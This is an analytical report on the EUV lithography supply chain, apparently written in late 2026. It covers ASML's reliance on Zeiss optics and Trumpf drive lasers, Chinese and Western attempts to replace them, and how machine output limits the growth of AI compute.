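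ASML used to design the complete laser unit in consultation with Trumpf's specialists, and Trumpf built the modules to ASML's detailed specifications. Around 2021 ASML handed Trumpf the architecture, the design process and responsibility for the finished product. Jonathan Mueller, principal architect at Trumpf, says in TNO-ESI's *Trumpf strategic partner of ASML with help of ESI* that ASML found it impractical to keep a large team that mostly connected Trumpf's modules. TNO-ESI, a Dutch research group for systems engineering, coached Trumpf through the change. Three architects from each company then worked on an entirely new generation of the laser, the MK5. ASML specified what the laser had to do in the machine but only sketched how Trumpf should achieve it.

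The new laser that Trumpf (2025) announced in October 2025 is probably this MK5. Trumpf had just tested it successfully for the first time and planned to start series production and first deliveries to ASML in 2026. It has more than 450,000 parts, a similar number to the 2020 laser, but weighs over 20 tonnes, compared with a little over 10 tonnes for the older one. ASML expects the new laser to be more powerful and reliable and to use less energy. *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine* (Frontier | Winston, 2026) reports that series production has begun this year, but it comes from a pseudonymous newsletter, which is a weak source for such a claim.

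### Access Laser

Trumpf in turn relies on other companies for some critical parts. The low-power lasers that start the pulse have come from Access Laser of Everett, Washington. Trumpf bought 85 percent of the company in October 2017, when Access had about 60 employees in the United States and China, according to *Trumpf acquires majority stake in EUV source maker Access Laser* (Holton, 2017). Leibinger called Access a core partner in the EUV business. Access's precision lasers emit between 0.1 and 50 watts, which Trumpf's amplifiers raise to the power needed.

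Owning Access protects Trumpf against a competitor buying the company or the company changing its strategy, but a fire in Everett or a US export rule could still cut off the seed lasers, and a drive laser can't work without them. Each drive laser contains two, so the 48 EUV machines that ASML sold in 2025 needed only 96, plus spares. Trumpf could probably store a year's supply of seed lasers far more easily than a year's supply of 20-tonne drive lasers. These details about Access date from 2017, and Trumpf may since have moved or duplicated the production.

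The supply chain includes at least one more American part, the synthetic diamond windows through which the beam enters and leaves the amplifiers. Diamond absorbs very little of the light and conducts heat away. According to Frontier | Winston, the optics company II-VI supplies the windows and expanded its capacity for Trumpf in 2018. Anyone building a second drive laser would need such windows too, and might have to compete with Trumpf for them.

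### Gigaphoton and Mitsubishi Electric

The best evidence on whether another company could build the laser comes from Gigaphoton, a Japanese maker of lithography light sources. It developed a complete EUV source to rival Cymer's, using tin droplets and its own carbon dioxide laser. Mitsubishi Electric supplied the amplifiers from 2012. In October 2013 the two companies announced a 20-kilowatt drive laser (*Japanese partners develop new laser for EUV lithography*, 2013). At the time, ASML's source was running on about 12 kilowatts at the droplet.

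Gigaphoton's slides from 2021 show the same basic architecture as Trumpf's. For a 330-watt source, the seed stage delivers 100 watts and four amplifiers raise this to 5, 10, 20 and finally 30 kilowatts, of which 25 kilowatts reach the tin. Gigaphoton installed the full amplifier system in 2016 and reached 27 kilowatts. ASML's strongest laser at the time had reached about 30 kilowatts in factory tests. After about four years of work on the amplifiers, Mitsubishi Electric had nearly matched Trumpf in raw power.

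The rest of the source was less mature. *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022), a Gigaphoton paper, reports up to 300 watts of EUV light, but only in short runs. In a test at around 125 watts, the collector mirror lost less than 0.15 percent of its reflectivity per billion pulses. Gigaphoton's laser fired 100,000 times a second, so a billion pulses take less than three hours. At a loss of 0.15 percent per billion pulses, the mirror would lose 15 percent in 12 days of non-stop firing. ASML's customers now run their sources for well over a year before changing the collector.

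Gigaphoton was still presenting results in December 2022, and it is unclear whether or when it formally ended the programme. Its source never went into a commercial EUV machine. Like Zeiss's would-be rivals, Gigaphoton probably had nobody to sell to, because ASML had bought its competitor and would have had to replace its own source with Gigaphoton's, even if Gigaphoton's was better.

Mitsubishi Electric got much further than Zygo did with its small research optics, since its amplifiers were full-size and designed for chip production. Its work shows that a second company can build amplifiers of the right size, but it never had the chance to prove that they could run around the clock in a chip factory for years. It is also unclear how much of the team and equipment Mitsubishi Electric has kept.

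### Whether ASML could replace the laser sooner than the mirrors

If Trumpf stopped supplying lasers, production of new EUV machines would halt once existing stock ran out, just as surely as if Zeiss stopped supplying optics. But ASML could still make DUV machines, which use a different kind of laser, whereas losing Zeiss would threaten its whole business.

The laser is easier to replace than the mirrors in one important respect, because it is separate from the rest of the machine. Any laser that supplied the source with a beam of the same power, pulse shape and timing could in principle take its place, whereas mirrors from another maker would have to fit an optical design in which every surface depends on the others. A mediocre laser is also less harmful than a mediocre mirror, because it reduces the amount of light but cannot blur the image.

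By a rough calculation, replacing a 40-kilowatt laser with a 27-kilowatt one like Mitsubishi Electric's would give the machine 68 percent as much EUV light, if the tin converted the laser's light equally well. An NXE:3800E would still print at least 150 wafers an hour instead of 220. Mirrors with 65 rather than 70 percent reflectivity could cut the output to about 90. The laser estimate is optimistic because Mitsubishi Electric's laser fired shorter pulses at twice the rate. ASML would have to adapt the droplet generator and the timing, and might get less light from the tin.

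The cost of a second laser programme would not be much of an obstacle for ASML either. Frontier | Winston puts Trumpf's EUV sales at €724 million in the year to June 2025. That is about €15 million for each of the 48 machines ASML sold in 2025, or 6 percent of the average price of a Low-NA machine. The true price of a laser is probably lower, since the sales presumably include spare parts and service. The same newsletter estimates that Trumpf had invested about €250 million in EUV by 2017, less than a tenth of ASML's outstanding loans and advance payments to Zeiss.

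Instead, ASML has made itself more dependent on Trumpf. Until about 2021 ASML designed the complete laser unit, so it could have written the specifications for another supplier and checked the result. This was close to the "dual competence" that ASML says it seeks for parts with a single source. Trumpf then took over the design, and ASML's former laser architects will know less about each new generation. ASML keeps some practical knowledge from servicing the lasers, but far less than it would need to design one. Its technicians, whom Trumpf trains, do over 95 percent of the service work on installed lasers, according to Schilling in *The reliability of our products is key*.

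Proving that a replacement laser is reliable would probably take the longest. Chipmakers need the amount of light in each exposure to stay constant, which requires tight control of the energy in every pulse. ASML's sources already kept the error below 0.5 percent in 2017. The laser is also available more than 99 percent of the time, according to Schilling's article, which means less than 88 hours of downtime a year. Engineers can measure a new laser's power in an afternoon, but they need months of continuous operation to find faults that occur only every few weeks. No public record shows how long ASML takes to qualify a drive laser, so any estimate of this step is partly a guess.

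A newcomer would also have to match a source whose power keeps rising. ASML's strongest industrial source now delivers 600 watts, and the company demonstrated 1,000 watts in February 2026 (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). ASML's Michael Purvis sees a fairly clear path to 1,500 watts (CGTN, 2026). Gigaphoton's plans for a source of just 500 watts called for 50 kilowatts from the last amplifier, nearly twice what Mitsubishi Electric had achieved.

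However, the 1,000-watt method might let a second company supply some of the lasers. It hits each droplet with two pre-pulses at a wavelength of 1 micrometre before the carbon dioxide laser fires the main pulse, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*. The pre-pulses therefore need a different type of laser, and many companies, including Trumpf, make lasers at that wavelength. The main pulse would still require a large carbon dioxide laser. Only a different kind of EUV source, such as those a few start-ups are developing, might not need one.

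Past development times suggest roughly how long a replacement would take. Mitsubishi Electric needed about four years to reach 27 kilowatts. Trumpf took about five years from the handover to the planned first deliveries of its new laser, although part of that time went into reorganising the company. An experienced laser maker with ASML's full support might therefore deliver a usable drive laser in three to five years, and sooner if it could copy Trumpf's design. The laser looks replaceable within a few years mainly because other companies already know how to build large carbon dioxide lasers. By contrast, nobody outside Zeiss has made full-size EUV optics in series, and even Zeiss took four years to make its first High-NA optics.

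## Attempts to replace both suppliers, in China and in the West

China has the strongest reason of any country to replace Carl Zeiss SMT and Trumpf. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and US pressure on the Netherlands has blocked such sales since 2019. Nikon, Zygo and Gigaphoton probably lacked a customer for their EUV work. A Chinese supplier would have customers, because Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's EUV machines, and the state pays for the development. If money and a guaranteed buyer are enough to reproduce the optics and the laser, China should be the first to do it.

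News of an EUV breakthrough can refer to very different achievements. A laboratory can make EUV light by firing a modest laser at tin. To print a test pattern, it also needs a way to form a sharp image, but the exposure can take hours and only has to work once. A machine in a chip factory must print thousands of wafers a day, align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres, and run nearly around the clock for years. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips from its EUV machines came out 18 years later, in 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

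### The prototype in Shenzhen

According to the same investigation, a secret government project had built an EUV prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. After failing to match the size of the originals, they made the prototype many times larger to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. By December 2025 it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The account rests mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese authorities did not comment.

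The optics lag furthest behind. The two people told Reuters that the prototype trails ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to obtain optics like Zeiss's. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Changchun brought EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still need considerable refinement. No figures for reflectivity or shape error are public, so outsiders cannot compare the mirrors with any generation of Zeiss's.

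Many of the prototype's parts are foreign. The project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. The prototype shows that China can assemble a working EUV source and guide its light, but not that Chinese companies can make all the parts. Second-hand parts are scarce, so China would have to replace each of them before it could produce machines in volume.

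Recruitment has probably helped more with the light source than with the mirrors. China has offered experts abroad signing bonuses that start at $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit, Lin Nan, used to head light-source technology at ASML. Lin's team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. ASML's former engineers know how to shape the tin and time the laser because ASML developed that part itself, but the people who know how to polish and measure the mirrors mostly work for Zeiss.

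The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In July 2026 the machine was still years from production, according to Reuters in The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026).

### Chinese light sources in late 2026

In October 2026, Richard Yu, an executive at the Chinese electronics company Huawei, acknowledged that China still relies on DUV machines while domestic teams work on EUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026). Huawei is trying to get more out of older machines with chip layouts that shorten the wiring. Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger* had reported that Huawei was preparing an EUV machine for mass production in 2026, a forecast that has failed. That machine would have used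 laser-induced discharge plasma, in which a small laser vaporises tin and an electric discharge heats the vapour, so it would not have needed a drive laser like Trumpf's.

The most detailed public figures come from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up that exhibited an EUV source in October 2026. Its product page lists a 1,000-watt drive laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous operation, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). Exhibition staff said 90 percent of the components were domestic and expected mass production in three to five years. That estimate covers only the source. It is unclear whether the exhibited system was the one on the product page, or where in the system Langdao measured the light.

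Langdao's source is roughly as powerful as Cymer's were between 2010 and 2012, when they went from 10 to 30 watts. Cymer and ASML then needed about four more years to reach 210 watts. In 2018, ASML's machines printed 125 wafers an hour with a 250-watt source, so a machine with a 15-watt source would print seven or eight, even with mirrors as good as Zeiss's. If it ran half the time, it would make about 33,000 exposures a year, enough for about 2,200 wafers of a chip with 15 EUV layers. An NXE:3800E that runs 90 percent of the time makes about 1.7 million exposures a year, enough for 115,000 such wafers.

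Langdao turns about 1.5 percent of its laser power into EUV light. At that efficiency, producing 250 watts would take a much larger drive laser, of about 17 kilowatts, which is in the range where Trumpf and Mitsubishi Electric spent years working on their amplifiers. Langdao's efficiency is higher than the roughly 1 percent that ASML achieved in the late 2010s if it measured the light where it leaves the source, but well below ASML's 5 percent if it measured at the plasma. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies output power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems. A 100-hour run lasts just over four days, while ASML's sources run for over a year between collector changes.

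No public information connects Langdao's source to the Shenzhen prototype, which may have a stronger one. Langdao's figures are therefore not necessarily the best that China can do.

The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, pointed out that the South Korean company Esol has also built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but considers this of little significance for commercial production. Ahn suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-backed projects must show results and attract new funding.

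Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, was more optimistic in Reuters' investigation. Koch has no doubt that a Chinese EUV source is technically feasible and considers it only a matter of time, because China can copy a technology that already works. But Koch would call it meaningful progress only if the source had enough power, ran reliably and did not contaminate the machine too much. Langdao's published figures show too little power and include little about reliability or contamination.

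### Zeiss lenses in Chinese DUV machines

China's work on DUV machines gives a better idea of how quickly it can turn a prototype into a product. Ahn said that China had announced a DUV machine years ago and that there was still no word of anyone using it in mass production. Later, in July 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that China had begun to mass-produce immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between lens and wafer. The Standard reported that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna leads the effort and that the plan is for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

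According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), the Financial Times later gave a higher target of 12 machines by the end of 2026 for Yuliangsheng, a start-up whose teams Aishengna has taken over. The two figures may describe the same effort. For comparison, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at 130 machines a year.

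Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly contains projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but industry sources said such lenses could come from the second-hand market. Huawei's investment arm has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a precision optics company meant to close the gap in optics, and in RSLaser, which makes DUV light sources. UBS estimates that Chinese lithography is about where ASML was in 2004, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative*.

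The optics are thus a bottleneck in both programmes. DUV lenses and EUV mirrors both require extremely accurate polishing and measurement, so if Chinese companies still depend on Zeiss for DUV lenses, they will probably find it even harder to replace Zeiss in EUV. Success with DUV lenses would not guarantee good EUV mirrors, because the lenses are made of glass and have no molybdenum and silicon coating.

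However, the DUV programme also shows how China could speed up. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan describes Huawei as the project manager the industry used to lack. Lin argues that a prototype achieves little by itself, because thousands of suppliers and customers have to work together. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is now testing the new machines on real wafers. Lin thinks export controls encourage this by pushing Chinese factories to work with domestic toolmakers. A newcomer in the West would struggle to get that kind of practice while ASML's machines are on sale.

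### Whether China has an ASML machine

China would not need to build its first EUV machine if it had obtained one from ASML. In meetings in the first half of 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Bloomberg first reported this on 19 June. ASML denied having sent China a complete EUV machine or any part made specifically for one, as Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China after report*.

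After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington listing 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. It also argued there that it would notice if a machine lost its connection, and that customers cannot move one without ASML's help. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) reports that senior US officials nevertheless claimed to have evidence that ASML had shipped special transport equipment and other components to China. The officials showed no documents and did not claim to have proof of a complete machine in China.

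ASML has an interest in denying the accusation, but its argument is strong. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and takes a long time to install and calibrate. Only a handful of companies own one, and one of them would be missing a machine if the accusation were true. Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that some industry observers ridiculed the claim.

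Individual parts are easier to hide than whole machines. ASML's statement covers only its own shipments, not anything a former owner or dealer may have resold. The sources in Shenzhen mentioned salvaged ASML components but did not say whether they came from EUV or DUV machines. China may therefore have some EUV parts without having an EUV machine.

Even a complete EUV machine would not give China a replacement for Zeiss or Trumpf. Engineers could measure the mirrors to learn their target shape and coating, but they could not learn from a finished mirror how Zeiss polished it. The machine's collector would also wear out, and ASML would not supply a new one. At best, China would gain a good model to copy and one working machine, compared with the 314 in use elsewhere.

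### Free-electron lasers, X-rays and nanoimprint

Western companies can buy ASML's machines, so they have little reason to copy Zeiss's mirrors or Trumpf's laser. Three are instead developing methods that avoid the mirrors, the laser, or both.

| Method | Needs Trumpf's laser | Needs Zeiss's optics | Public result | Company's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-electron laser (xLight) | No | Yes, except the collector | Prototype in development, December 2025 | First wafers in 2028 |
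| X-ray lithography (Substrate) | No | No | Test patterns, October 2025 | Chips from its own factory in 2028 |
| Nanoimprint (Canon) | No | No | Machine delivered for research, September 2024 | Wider use in chip production |

xLight, a Californian start-up, wants to replace the tin plasma with a free-electron laser. A particle accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swerve from side to side, and they emit light with the wavelength

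λ = λᵤ / (2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

Here λᵤ is the length over which the magnet pattern repeats, γ is proportional to the energy of the electrons, and K depends on the strength of the magnets. If the pattern repeats every 3 centimetres and K is 1, producing light of 13.5 nanometres requires a γ of about 1,300, or an electron energy of 660 million electronvolts. Such an accelerator is tens of metres long, which is too big for a single EUV machine, so xLight wants one accelerator to supply up to 20 machines. A breakdown could then stop all 20 unless the factory had a spare accelerator.

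FLASH, a research laser in Hamburg, made EUV light this way in 2006, at wavelengths around 13.5 nanometres, but its average power was less than a watt. xLight has to produce a thousand watts or more and keep the accelerator running as reliably as factory equipment. The company raised $40 million in July 2025, and that December the US Department of Commerce signed a preliminary agreement to provide up to $150 million for a prototype.

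If xLight's free-electron laser succeeds, ASML could do without Trumpf's drive laser. It could also do without the collector, because the beam already points in one direction, though new mirrors would have to carry the light to each machine. A Low-NA machine would still need its other ten Zeiss mirrors, so the new laser would not help ASML if Zeiss stopped delivering. The laser could ease the shortage of optics a little, because a machine with more light prints more wafers with the same mirrors, as long as the mirrors can stand the heat.

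Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to replace the whole machine. It also uses a particle accelerator, but to make X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. In October 2025 it announced $100 million in funding and published images of test patterns with features of about 12 nanometres, close to the 13-nanometre resolution of a Low-NA machine. It plans to make chips in its own factories, so it would compete with chipmakers such as TSMC rather than supply ASML.

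The images show that Substrate can print a fine pattern, but not how many wafers it can print in an hour, how many defects it leaves or how long its masks last. IBM's experience with X-rays is a reason for caution. It printed working test chips and installed a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator, at its plant in East Fishkill, New York, in the early 1990s, but later gave up, partly because the masks were hard to make and ordinary lithography kept improving. Substrate aims for production in 2028, which would leave it three years for a step that took ASML most of two decades.

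Canon's nanoimprint machines are closest to normal factory equipment. They press a template into a liquid film on the wafer, harden the film with ultraviolet light and lift the template off, so they need neither EUV light nor projection mirrors. Canon's current model, launched in October 2023, can print lines as narrow as 14 nanometres. Canon delivered one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, in September 2024.

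Nanoimprint has other weaknesses. The template touches the wafer, so particles can damage both, and a flaw in the template reappears in every copy. The template is also harder to make than an EUV mask, because its pattern is the same size as the one printed on the wafer, while the mask's is at least four times larger. Memory chips can tolerate some defects because they contain spare cells to replace faulty ones. Large AI processors tolerate fewer, and no chipmaker is known to produce leading-edge processors with nanoimprint. The method might take over some memory layers and free EUV machines for other work, but this would only slightly reduce the need for Zeiss's optics.

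### How long a second source would take

Becoming a second supplier to ASML is a different project from building an independent Chinese machine, because a second supplier could use ASML's specifications and test its parts in machines that already work. Past development times suggest that a second supplier would need three to five years to develop the drive laser.

The optics would take longer. A new supplier would probably need two to four years to build its polishing and measuring equipment and train its staff. Zeiss took four years from the first High-NA mirrors to the first delivery, so a newcomer might need three to five years to make its first complete set of the smaller Low-NA optics. Reaching steady production might take another one to three years. The total is six to twelve years, so a company that began in 2027 would start series deliveries between 2033 and 2039. The estimate is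 rough, but it is consistent with the five years Zeiss took to go from a record mirror to series optics.

China has to develop everything at once, but it has already started. ASML took about nine years from its pre-production machines of 2010 to the first commercial chips in 2019. China might need only half as long because it knows which approach works. If the Shenzhen prototype produces its first working chips between 2028 and 2030, commercial chips would follow between about 2032, if China needs half of ASML's time, and 2039, if it needs all of it. The experts in Jo's article doubt that China will manage it before the mid-2030s, which is within this range. They disagree less with the sources in Shenzhen than it seems, because the target of 2028 or 2030 refers to working chips from a prototype and not to factory production.

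Unlimited state money could shorten these times, mainly by letting engineers try more things at once. China can pay for several competing teams, scrap mirrors without worrying about the cost and promise to buy the result. But each polishing pass depends on the measurement before it, and more money can't shorten a year-long test. Even with state support, the DUV programme appears to depend on Zeiss lenses.

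AI could help in a different way, by speeding up the thinking between experiments. It can design optics, write control software and search measurement data for the cause of an error. A simple formula shows how much time this could save:

new time = old time × (p + (1 − p) / s)

Here p is the share of time spent on physical work such as construction, polishing and endurance tests, and s is how many times faster AI makes the rest. If the optics would take nine years without AI and two thirds of that is physical work, they would still take six years even if design and analysis were instantaneous.

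AI might also reduce the physical work. If it predicted more accurately how a mirror responds to polishing, engineers would need fewer passes, and good simulations could replace some failed prototypes. But AI cannot halve the time it takes to construct a clean, vibration-free building or to prove that a machine runs reliably for a year, so the three-year total that would come from halving the physical work as well is too optimistic. About four years looks like the shortest plausible time for a second source of optics, assuming ample money, very capable AI and full cooperation from ASML. Without all three, six to twelve years remains the better estimate.

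## The expansion of 2026 to 2028: how far the two suppliers limit AI compute

If a second source of EUV optics would take six to twelve years, ASML's output until the early 2030s depends on how quickly Zeiss and Trumpf can expand. All three companies are now raising production because chipmakers want more machines for AI chips than ASML can build.

### ASML's output plan

In April 2026 ASML planned to deliver at least 60 Low-NA machines during the year, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July ASML (2026) raised the figure to around 65, announced 30 percent more capacity for 2027 and said it was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with the 44 Low-NA sales ASML recorded in 2025. High-NA adds only four or five machines in 2026.

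By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was saying that supply "as currently planned for both 2027 and 2028" would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* reports that ASML is now considering perhaps a dozen machines on top of the 110 in its plan.

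ASML can reach 110 machines a year in its existing buildings. Fouquet and finance chief Roger Dassen said on the July earnings call that, to get there, ASML is moving prototypes and research machines out of the cleanroom cabins where it assembles products and shortening the build cycle (Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). It started work on a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, but does not expect the first phase to open until 2029.

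Forecasts of ASML's maximum output have quickly become outdated. Two days before the July announcement, Reuters put the theoretical maximum without new factory space at 90 machines a year, according to Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* (2026). In March the analyst Dylan Patel had expected a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. ASML now hopes to reach that output two years earlier, which makes any claim about a fixed ceiling in 2030 somewhat doubtful.

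Wafer capacity is also growing faster than the number of machines, because newer machines are faster. Dassen said that 30 percent more machines in 2027 than in 2026 would provide about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines. ASML is selling its last NXE:3600D machines this year, which process 160 wafers an hour, while the latest version of the NXE:3800E processes 230. If the older model made up a third of the 2026 machines and none of the 2027 machines, the average new machine would be 11 percent faster in 2027, which would account for the difference.

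### What Zeiss and Trumpf have to deliver

A Low-NA machine contains eleven Zeiss mirrors, including the collector. ASML's plan therefore requires about 715 mirrors in 2026 and 1,210 in 2028, plus spare collectors for installed machines. Zeiss also makes the lenses for ASML's immersion DUV machines, and ASML wants to raise its output of those from about 130 in 2026 to 170 in 2027 and possibly 220 in 2028.

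Tom's Hardware reports that Zeiss is adding around 25,000 square metres of production and related space in Oberkochen. Staff began moving into the first finished building in July 2026, four years after Zeiss broke ground, and the other buildings will follow in stages. Zeiss is also building a factory in Wetzlar, and in autumn 2025 it added 300 square metres of cleanroom in Rossdorf. The company has not published how many sets of optics any of these sites will produce.

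More floor space cannot shorten the work on a mirror, because each round of polishing has to wait for a measurement, but it lets Zeiss work on more mirrors at once. The effect on output is the same as in any production line:

mirrors finished per year = mirrors in production / years per mirror

If a Low-NA mirror takes six months to make, a round figure for illustration, Zeiss would need about 360 in production at any time to finish 715 a year, and about 600 to finish 1,210. The new buildings provide room for the extra mirrors and for the machines that polish, coat and measure them. Zeiss can deliver the first additional mirrors from a new hall only after it has equipped the hall, trained the staff and worked on the mirrors for months.

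Because of this delay, decisions made years ago largely determine how many optics Zeiss can deliver by 2028. Zeiss broke ground in Oberkochen in 2022, before the AI boom. Another building of that size, started today, would open in 2030 if it took as long. Until then, extra output would have to come from more shifts, better use of existing space, fewer rejected mirrors or fewer rounds of polishing.

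Zeiss says it can meet the rising demand and expand further if necessary (van Gerven, 2026, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*). There is some reason to doubt this, because Zeiss held up the production of EUV machines in the late 2010s, when chipmakers first ordered them in large numbers, and again during the pandemic chip boom.

A smaller shortage occurred in 2026. ASML delivered few immersion DUV machines in the first half of the year because in 2025 it had told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer than customers ended up wanting. Dassen expected ASML to catch up substantially in the second half. This shortage involved lenses rather than EUV mirrors, but it shows that Zeiss can deliver too little even with a capable factory if ASML's forecast is too low.

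In October Fouquet told investors that ASML's supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor, although ASML's annual report for 2025 states that Zeiss's capacity limits how many systems ASML can produce. Both can be true, because the annual report describes a permanent dependence, whereas Fouquet was talking about the present, when ASML's own assembly may be the slower step. As ASML speeds up assembly, it will use up any spare capacity Zeiss has. Fouquet also had a reason to reassure investors. Neither company publishes how many optics sets Zeiss could deliver in 2028.

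Less is known about Trumpf's capacity. According to the website Live in the Future, Trumpf spokesperson Manuel Thoma told Reuters that the company was "fully prepared to meet ASML's EUV demand over the next three years", which means until mid-2029. The website is a weak source, but it attributes the quote to a named person and a news agency. The quote does not support the website's claim that Trumpf's three-year horizon locks ASML into building 60, 80 and then 90 machines, and ASML announced higher figures within days.

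Thoma spoke before ASML made its plan for 110 machines public, though Trumpf probably knew ASML's forecasts. Trumpf may also have to supply more than the number of new machines suggests, because more powerful light sources need stronger lasers and some upgrades of installed machines may require laser parts. Still, nobody has reported a shortage of drive lasers during the current expansion, and Zeiss looks like the tighter limit.

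### From machines to gigawatts

AI companies usually measure their plans in gigawatts, the electrical power that their data centres can draw. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated how many EUV machines it takes to make the chips for one gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI processors. One gigawatt of Rubin systems requires about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 wafers of DRAM.

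Patel gave 20 EUV layers for a 3-nanometre wafer and a total of about 2 million exposures. The other two layer counts in the table are estimates. The count for 5-nanometre chips falls within the 10 to 14 layers that Live in the Future gives, and the count for DRAM comes from the exposures left in Patel's total after subtracting those for the 3- and 5-nanometre wafers.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
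|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers | 55,000 × 20 layers | 1.1 million exposures |
| 5-nanometre wafers | 6,000 × about 12 layers | 0.07 million exposures |
| DRAM wafers | 170,000 × about 5 layers | 0.8 million exposures |
| All wafers for one gigawatt | Sum, rounded | 2 million exposures |
| One machine in a year | 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% | 0.59 million exposures |
| Machines needed | 2 million / 0.59 million | 3.4 |

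The arithmetic is correct, and Patel rounds the result to three and a half machines. Each year, they would produce enough chips for one gigawatt of data centres, or five gigawatts over five years.

The least certain number is the 75 wafers an hour, and this assumption alone makes the estimates of machines per gigawatt differ almost threefold. At its rated speed, an NXE:3800E makes about 1.7 million exposures a year, so a gigawatt would take only 1.2 machines. Live in the Future assumes an average of 200 wafers an hour and 7,000 productive hours a year for all installed machines, which gives 1.4 machines per gigawatt.

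Factories probably fall well short of ASML's rating. That rating applies to a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre, and a layer that needs more light takes longer to expose. Machines also spend time processing test wafers and waiting for the next batch.

A rough check supports a lower figure. At Live in the Future's rate, about 280 machines could make 392 million exposures a year. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, guessed that the industry produces about 150,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips a month, which would take 36 million exposures a year. One of the main uses of EUV would then occupy less than a tenth of the machines' capacity, yet chipmakers are competing for more machines, which suggests that the rate is too high. Even so, 75 may be too low for the newest machines. The calculations below use 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which makes EUV look scarcer than the other estimates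 do.

Dylan Patel expected about 700 EUV machines by the end of 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else. ASML's later plan allows somewhat more. About 300 machines were in use at the start of 2026, and the planned deliveries would bring the total to 560 by the end of 2028, enough for 165 gigawatts a year. If ASML then kept building 110 machines a year, the total would reach 780 by the end of 2030, enough for about 230 gigawatts a year.

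On the same assumption, one set of Zeiss optics and one Trumpf laser support about 0.3 gigawatts of new AI chips each year the machine runs. The machines cost little compared with the data centres. Patel puts a gigawatt of data centre at about $50 billion and three and a half EUV machines at $1.2 billion, or 2.4 percent of that, and the machines keep making chips for many more years. AI companies could afford far higher prices for EUV machines, but paying more today would add few mirrors before 2029.

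### How fast EUV capacity grows

The yearly growth g of the world's EUV capacity is approximately

g ≈ N / M + p

where N is the number of machines added during the year, M is the number installed at its start, and p is the increase in the average machine's output.

Average output per machine rises because new machines are faster than old ones and because installed machines get field upgrades. If a new machine processes 230 wafers an hour and the average installed machine processes 200, each new machine counts for 1.15 average ones, which adds about 3 percentage points to yearly growth. Live in the Future estimates that upgrading an NXE:3600D raises its output by 30 to 40 percent. If half the installed machines received such an upgrade between 2026 and 2028, the total output of all installed machines would rise by 15 to 20 percent, or about 5 percent a year. Together, the two effects make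 p roughly 8 percent, though the upgrade figures are uncertain.

| Year | Machines at start | New Low-NA machines | Growth from new machines (N/M) | Growth including p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300 | 65 | 22% | 30% |
| 2027 | 365 | 85 | 23% | 31% |
| 2028 | 450 | 110 | 24% | 32% |
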